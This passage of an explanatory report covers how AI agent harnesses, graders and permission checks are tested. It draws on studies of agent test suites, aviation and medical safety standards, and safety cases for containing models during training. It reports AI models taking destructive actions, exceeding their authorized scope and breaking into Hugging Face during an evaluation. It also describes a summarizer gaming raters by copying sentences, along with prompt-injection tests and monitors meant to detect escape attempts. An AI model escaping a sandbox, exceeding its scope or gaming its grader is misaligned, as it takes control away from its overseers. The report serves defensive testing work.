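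The trial is small and preliminary, and the tool doesn't yet handle the code that trains neural networks. But the same approach might suit reward code, where a contract could require that a model's reasoning never reach the grader. A static analyzer could trace the reasoning through the code, much as taint analysis traces untrusted text through a tool server, and flag any path to the grader before training starts. A contract requiring a grader to reward only good summaries would be harder to check, because "good" has no exact definition.

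### Graders that work as intended

The 2019 experiments also included a case with no bug in the reward code. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* describes training a model to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. People preferred its summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time for news and 96% of the time for Reddit. But the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences, which it did in 98% of cases for news and 71% for Reddit.

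Copying made summaries more accurate, because a sentence taken from an article usually stays true. The researchers checked 30 news summaries and 30 Reddit summaries from the model that copied, and found that 29 and 26 were accurate. For a model trained on human-written summaries, the counts were 19 and 8. The instructions told raters to penalize inaccuracy but didn't mention copying. The researchers suspected that some raters checked mainly for copying because it was quick to do.

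Unit tests of the reward code would have passed, since the code was supposed to score the summaries people preferred higher. The problem was in the preferences. For Reddit posts, the hired raters and the researchers chose the same summary out of four only 38% of the time, when chance would give 25%. Two researchers agreed 61% of the time. Before training, a team can have both groups rate the same few hundred summaries, and use the results to rewrite the instructions or change how it checks the raters' work.

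## What developers test and what safety rules require

A fault in a grader, router or permission check can do a lot of damage, but developers have limited time to look for such faults. Public agent projects show how they spend that time, and safety standards show what evidence an industry accepts before people rely on a system.

### Where the tests go

For *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) collected about 127,000 test functions from 39 agent frameworks and 439 applications built with them. They sampled 377 functions from the frameworks and 382 from the applications, then manually identified which part of the agent each one tested.

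Tools and similar resources, such as parsers and databases, accounted for about 30% of the framework tests and 39% of the application tests. The model accounted for about 5% of the tests in both frameworks and applications, and prompts for about 1%. In older machine-learning projects, 24% to 30% of the tests covered the model. The paper's abstract gives a combined share of over 70% for tools and workflows. The detailed results give 65% for frameworks and 76% for applications, but these totals also include two other groups, one covering logs, metrics and outputs, and the other covering limits and settings such as guardrails and timeouts.

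The low share of tests for the model doesn't prove that developers neglect it. Hasan and colleagues counted only Python functions in files whose names begin with `test_`, so they would miss evaluations that a team runs elsewhere. Many teams also rent their model from a supplier and can't repair it. Ten projects supplied about 70% of the application tests, so the figures reflect those ten more than a typical project.

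The low share for prompts is harder to excuse, because teams write their own prompts and can change them. Hasan and colleagues describe a hypothetical home assistant that turns on the lights when someone says "It's too dark to read." After the supplier updates the model without notice, the assistant sometimes asks whether to turn on the lights instead of doing so. A team could detect this change by rerunning a fixed set of requests many times after each update. DeepEval, a tool that uses a second model to score answers like these, appeared in only 1.1% of the application tests.

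### Risk or ease?

Hasan and colleagues suggest that developers concentrate on the parts they can reliably control. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) provide more detailed evidence from ten popular agents. They traced the model's output through each harness and marked the code that depends on that output, such as code that reads a delete command and determines whether to run it. This code made up about 22% of the lines and 32% of the branches, the places where a program can take different paths.

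On average, the agents' tests ran 44% of these model-dependent lines, compared with 49% of all lines. To find out how much the tests checked, the researchers used mutation testing, in which a tool plants small faults in the code and counts how many make a test fail. The tests caught only 34% of the planted faults. About 38% were in code that no test ran, and another 26% were in code that tests ran but still passed.

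The researchers also examined 700 decisions in the model-dependent code. Tests never reached half of them. The table shows how often tests tried every outcome for some kinds of decision. The policy checks come from a separate classification of the same 700 decisions, so they overlap with the other rows.

| Kind of decision | Number in sample | Tests tried every outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Policy checks, such as whether to allow an action | 30 | 50% |
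| Handling tool calls | 165 | 38% |
| Handling the results of actions | 87 | 18% |
| Recovering from errors | 51 | 18% |
| Coordinating the agent's work | 98 | 14% |

Policy checks are both important and easy to test. A programmer can replace the policy with a fake one that returns "allow" in one test and "deny" in the next. Error recovery is no less important, but it is harder to test because the tester may have to recreate a long session up to the moment when something fails. In the Gemini CLI case, a user reportedly lost a folder of files because the harness misread a failed step. The pattern in the table therefore fits ease of testing better than risk, although Xiong and colleagues didn't measure how much harm each kind of decision could do or ask developers how they chose their tests.

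Developers can also make difficult code easier to test. The tests for Kimi Code, a coding agent, ran 93% of its model-dependent lines and caught 71% of the planted faults. Its developers wrote reusable fake models, scripted conversations and local servers, so a tester can set up a complicated session without starting from scratch. OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, also has many fake components, but its developers organized them less systematically, and its tests caught 53%. This comparison can't separate the effect of the reusable parts from the effect of a team that cares more about testing.

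More testing of this code does find faults. A tool that Xiong and colleagues built to generate tests for it found 122 bugs in the latest versions of the agents. Of these, 88 were previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 by the time the researchers submitted their paper. But the tool's tests detected only 43 (17%) of 250 past bugs in the agents, while the best competing tool detected 2.

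### Tests of attacks and of other routes

Developers test for attacks less often than for ordinary mistakes. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, reviewed 157 open-source agent projects. They found conventional tests in 87% and tests of security or safety in 61%. Only eight projects (5%) had tests for prompt injection or similar attacks. In prompt injection, text on a web page or in a file steers an agent away from what its user wants. The researchers identified 45 projects in which untrusted text might lead to a sensitive action, though they did not confirm that any of these routes was exploitable.

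Some tests of this kind need no model. Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser, has tests to confirm that adding login text to a web address doesn't bypass its list of banned sites. These tests can't show whether the model will follow an instruction hidden on a permitted page, so the team also needs behavioral evaluation.

Dai and colleagues also found that 152 of the 157 projects gave agents several ways to do similar things. For example, an agent might delete a file through a shell command, a file tool or a plug-in, and a check on one may not apply to the others. A tester could list every route and try the same forbidden deletion through each. The study records only which controls and tests a project contains, not how well they work.

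### Where the assumptions of component testing fail

Even thorough tests of the parts leave open how an agent will behave over a whole session. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, describe five mismatches between the assumptions of simple component testing and the way agents work. The agent that tidies folders illustrates all five:

- **Repeatability.** A tester expects the same test to give the same result, but the agent may keep a file in one run and delete it in the next.
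- **Decomposition.** Working parts should make a working whole, but the model may misunderstand a message that the harness delivered correctly.
- **Specification.** A requirement should be exact enough to check, and "delete what the user no longer needs" isn't.
- **Environment.** A test folder stays the same from run to run, while real folders, outside services and users' replies vary.
- **Time.** A result from before release should remain valid, but the agent's memory, its tools and the model behind it can all change.

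Mirto and colleagues acknowledge that several of these problems are old. Testers of distributed software have long dealt with results that vary between runs, and engineers who test controllers for physical machines have to consider changing surroundings. Agents make these problems worse because nobody can list all their possible actions, the effect of their ordinary-language instructions can change without notice, and their memory makes later behavior depend on earlier sessions.

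Many conventional testing methods still apply. Component tests suit code whose output depends predictably on its input, and interface tests can check that a tool accepts the arguments the harness sends. With fault injection, a tester can deliberately cause a file move to fail and check that the harness reports the failure to the model. Change control means recording the versions of the model and the tool definitions, so that an update to either prompts new tests. But these methods don't provide a way to combine their results into a claim about a whole session.

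The five mismatches are the researchers' own synthesis. Their review of 262 papers mainly shows what other researchers have studied. They classified 105 papers as mainly about behavior, 61 about safety, 47 about groups of agents, 35 about regulation and 14 about whether a result stays valid over time. They counted papers without weighing the evidence in them, so a large category isn't necessarily a mature one. One person selected all the papers. A second reviewer classified them independently and put 10 in the smallest category instead of 14.

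Few papers study how long the results of an agent evaluation stay valid, partly because the field has grown so quickly. This was the main subject of 7 of the 53 papers published before 2025 and 7 of the 209 published since, even as researchers produced far more ways to evaluate agents.

### What aviation asks of code

Industries where failures can kill people have more exact rules. DO-178C, published in 2011, is the standard that American and European authorities accept for software on aircraft. Developers write requirements, derive tests from them, and measure how much of the code's structure the tests cover. The coverage they need depends on the worst effect a failure could have.

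| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Every statement, both outcomes of every decision, and each condition's independent effect |
| B | Hazardous | Every statement and both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major | Every statement |
| D | Minor | None |
| E | No effect on safety | None |

Suppose a harness may delete a file only if the file is in the project folder and either the user has approved the deletion or the file is temporary:

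in folder **and** (approved **or** temporary)

A programmer types "and" instead of "or" by mistake. Two tests, one with all three conditions true and one with all three false, produce both outcomes and pass, which is enough for Level B. At Level A, the tests must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. For the code as typed, one of these tests must use a temporary file that is in the folder but that the user hasn't approved for deletion. The requirement allows the deletion but the code doesn't delete the file, so the test exposes the mistake. With three conditions, four well-chosen tests are enough, compared with eight to cover every combination.

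If the tests don't run some of the code, developers have to find out why. They may have missed a test or a requirement, or the code may do something nobody asked for. This reasoning doesn't work for a neural network's weights, because almost any input runs all of the network's code and no requirement corresponds to a particular weight.

### What the rules ask of learned parts

In a March 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed a different kind of evidence for learned parts. Developers define the conditions in which the part will operate and show that their data represent those conditions. They estimate how well the model will perform on new data and check that small changes in the input don't cause large changes in the output. They then test the trained model, and verify it again after converting it to run on the aircraft's computer, because the conversion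 can introduce faults.

The existing standards still cover the surrounding software and the code that runs the network. EASA also expects that developers will sometimes be unable to explain or verify a network well enough. They may then need to reduce the remaining risk, for example by monitoring the network's output and switching to a conventional backup. The concept paper is non-binding guidance. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on formal specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

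Car standards make a similar division. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which has less standing than a full international standard. Developers who follow it set safety requirements for the AI part, manage datasets with as much care as the design, test the trained part, argue that the remaining risk is acceptable and keep monitoring after the car is on the road. The conventional software still falls under ISO 26262, which highly recommends DO-178C's strictest form of coverage for the most safety-critical functions.

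Medical rules deal more directly with updates. Mirto and colleagues describe final guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration on change control plans for devices that use AI. In such a plan, a manufacturer can describe how it expects to modify a model and how it will test each modification. If the regulator accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This partly addresses the problem that a test result applies to only one set of weights, because the regulator reviews the retesting procedure as well as the current model.

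All these rules still require software testing, and they also require evidence about data and trained models. They fit narrow systems best because engineers can list the conditions such a system must handle, such as the light, weather and camera angles in which a network must recognize a runway. Nobody can make a comparable list for an agent that accepts any request on any computer.

The rules for conventional code are easier to apply to AI agents. A permission check is short enough for a developer to test as strictly as DO-178C requires. Level B would require tests to try both outcomes of all 30 policy checks in the sample from Xiong and colleagues, and the existing tests did this for 15. Those agents don't fly aircraft, and many of their users may accept a higher risk, but a company that lets an agent delete production data could reasonably apply the Level B requirement to the check that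 controls deletion.

### What decides the release of a frontier model

Frontier AI safety policies, which cover the most capable models, require a different kind of evidence. They depend heavily on evaluations of what a model can do, carried out during training and before and after release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes the policies as companies' protocols for keeping the risks of developing and deploying advanced models acceptable. METR introduced the idea in 2023 and has counted twelve such policies.

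California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out steps for evaluating and securing models. In May, OpenAI published a governance framework explaining how its practices align with both (OpenAI, 2026). Neither the act nor the code sets a coverage target for the harness.

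System cards typically report tests of dangerous capabilities, attempts to get around safeguards, and measurements of misconduct in simulated work, but they seldom report how thoroughly the developer tested the code that enforces permissions. A reader may therefore learn how often a model attempts a destructive action, but not how likely that code is to stop it.

Two of OpenAI's decisions in 2026 show how much judgment remains. The company released GPT-5.6 even though its system card described a tendency toward destructive actions. In September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. In both cases, the evidence came from running the model. Unit tests can't provide that evidence, because whether a model stays within scope depends on what it attempts. They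 can show which attempts the harness would block, and that should affect how much misconduct a company will accept in a model it releases.

Evidence about code matters more when the danger arises before release. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so a rule that applied only at release would have been too late. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models the company has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally that might get around oversight. In August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI was tightening sandboxing, network access and permissions across its research systems. It had also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) while it strengthened its safeguards, including conventional software.

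### Arguing that containment will work

A safety case could combine evidence about code and weights. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments.

The same method could apply to a training run. Suppose a company claims that no agent in the run will reach the internet without permission for long enough to do serious harm. The claim depends on several smaller ones, and each needs its own evidence:

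| Smaller claim | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|
| The sandbox blocks unauthorized connections | Code review, tests of every known route, and attacks by capable models |
| A monitor detects attempts to escape | Behavioral evaluation on planted attempts, including disguised ones |
| The run stops if the monitor fails | Fault injection: switch off the monitor and check that the run stops |
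| Staff respond correctly to an alert | Unannounced drills |

Most of the evidence for the claims about the sandbox and the automatic stop comes from software testing. Testing provides less evidence for the claim about the monitor if the monitor is itself a model, and almost none for the claim about staff. All four claims matter. Before the July break-in, OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but staff had set aside an early alert.

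Researchers have done little to connect behavioral results with safety cases. Of the 105 papers that Mirto and colleagues classified as mainly about behavior, none contributed a safety case or a method for building one, while 20 of the 35 papers on regulation did. The difference is partly due to their classification rules, which put papers whose main result was a safety case under regulation.

A company making a safety case for training would also need to specify when its evidence stops being valid. A sandbox that contained one model may not contain a more capable one, even if the sandbox's code hasn't changed. The model may get better at finding flaws during a long training run, so the company would have to repeat the attacks on the sandbox as training continues, using a model at least as capable as the one inside.
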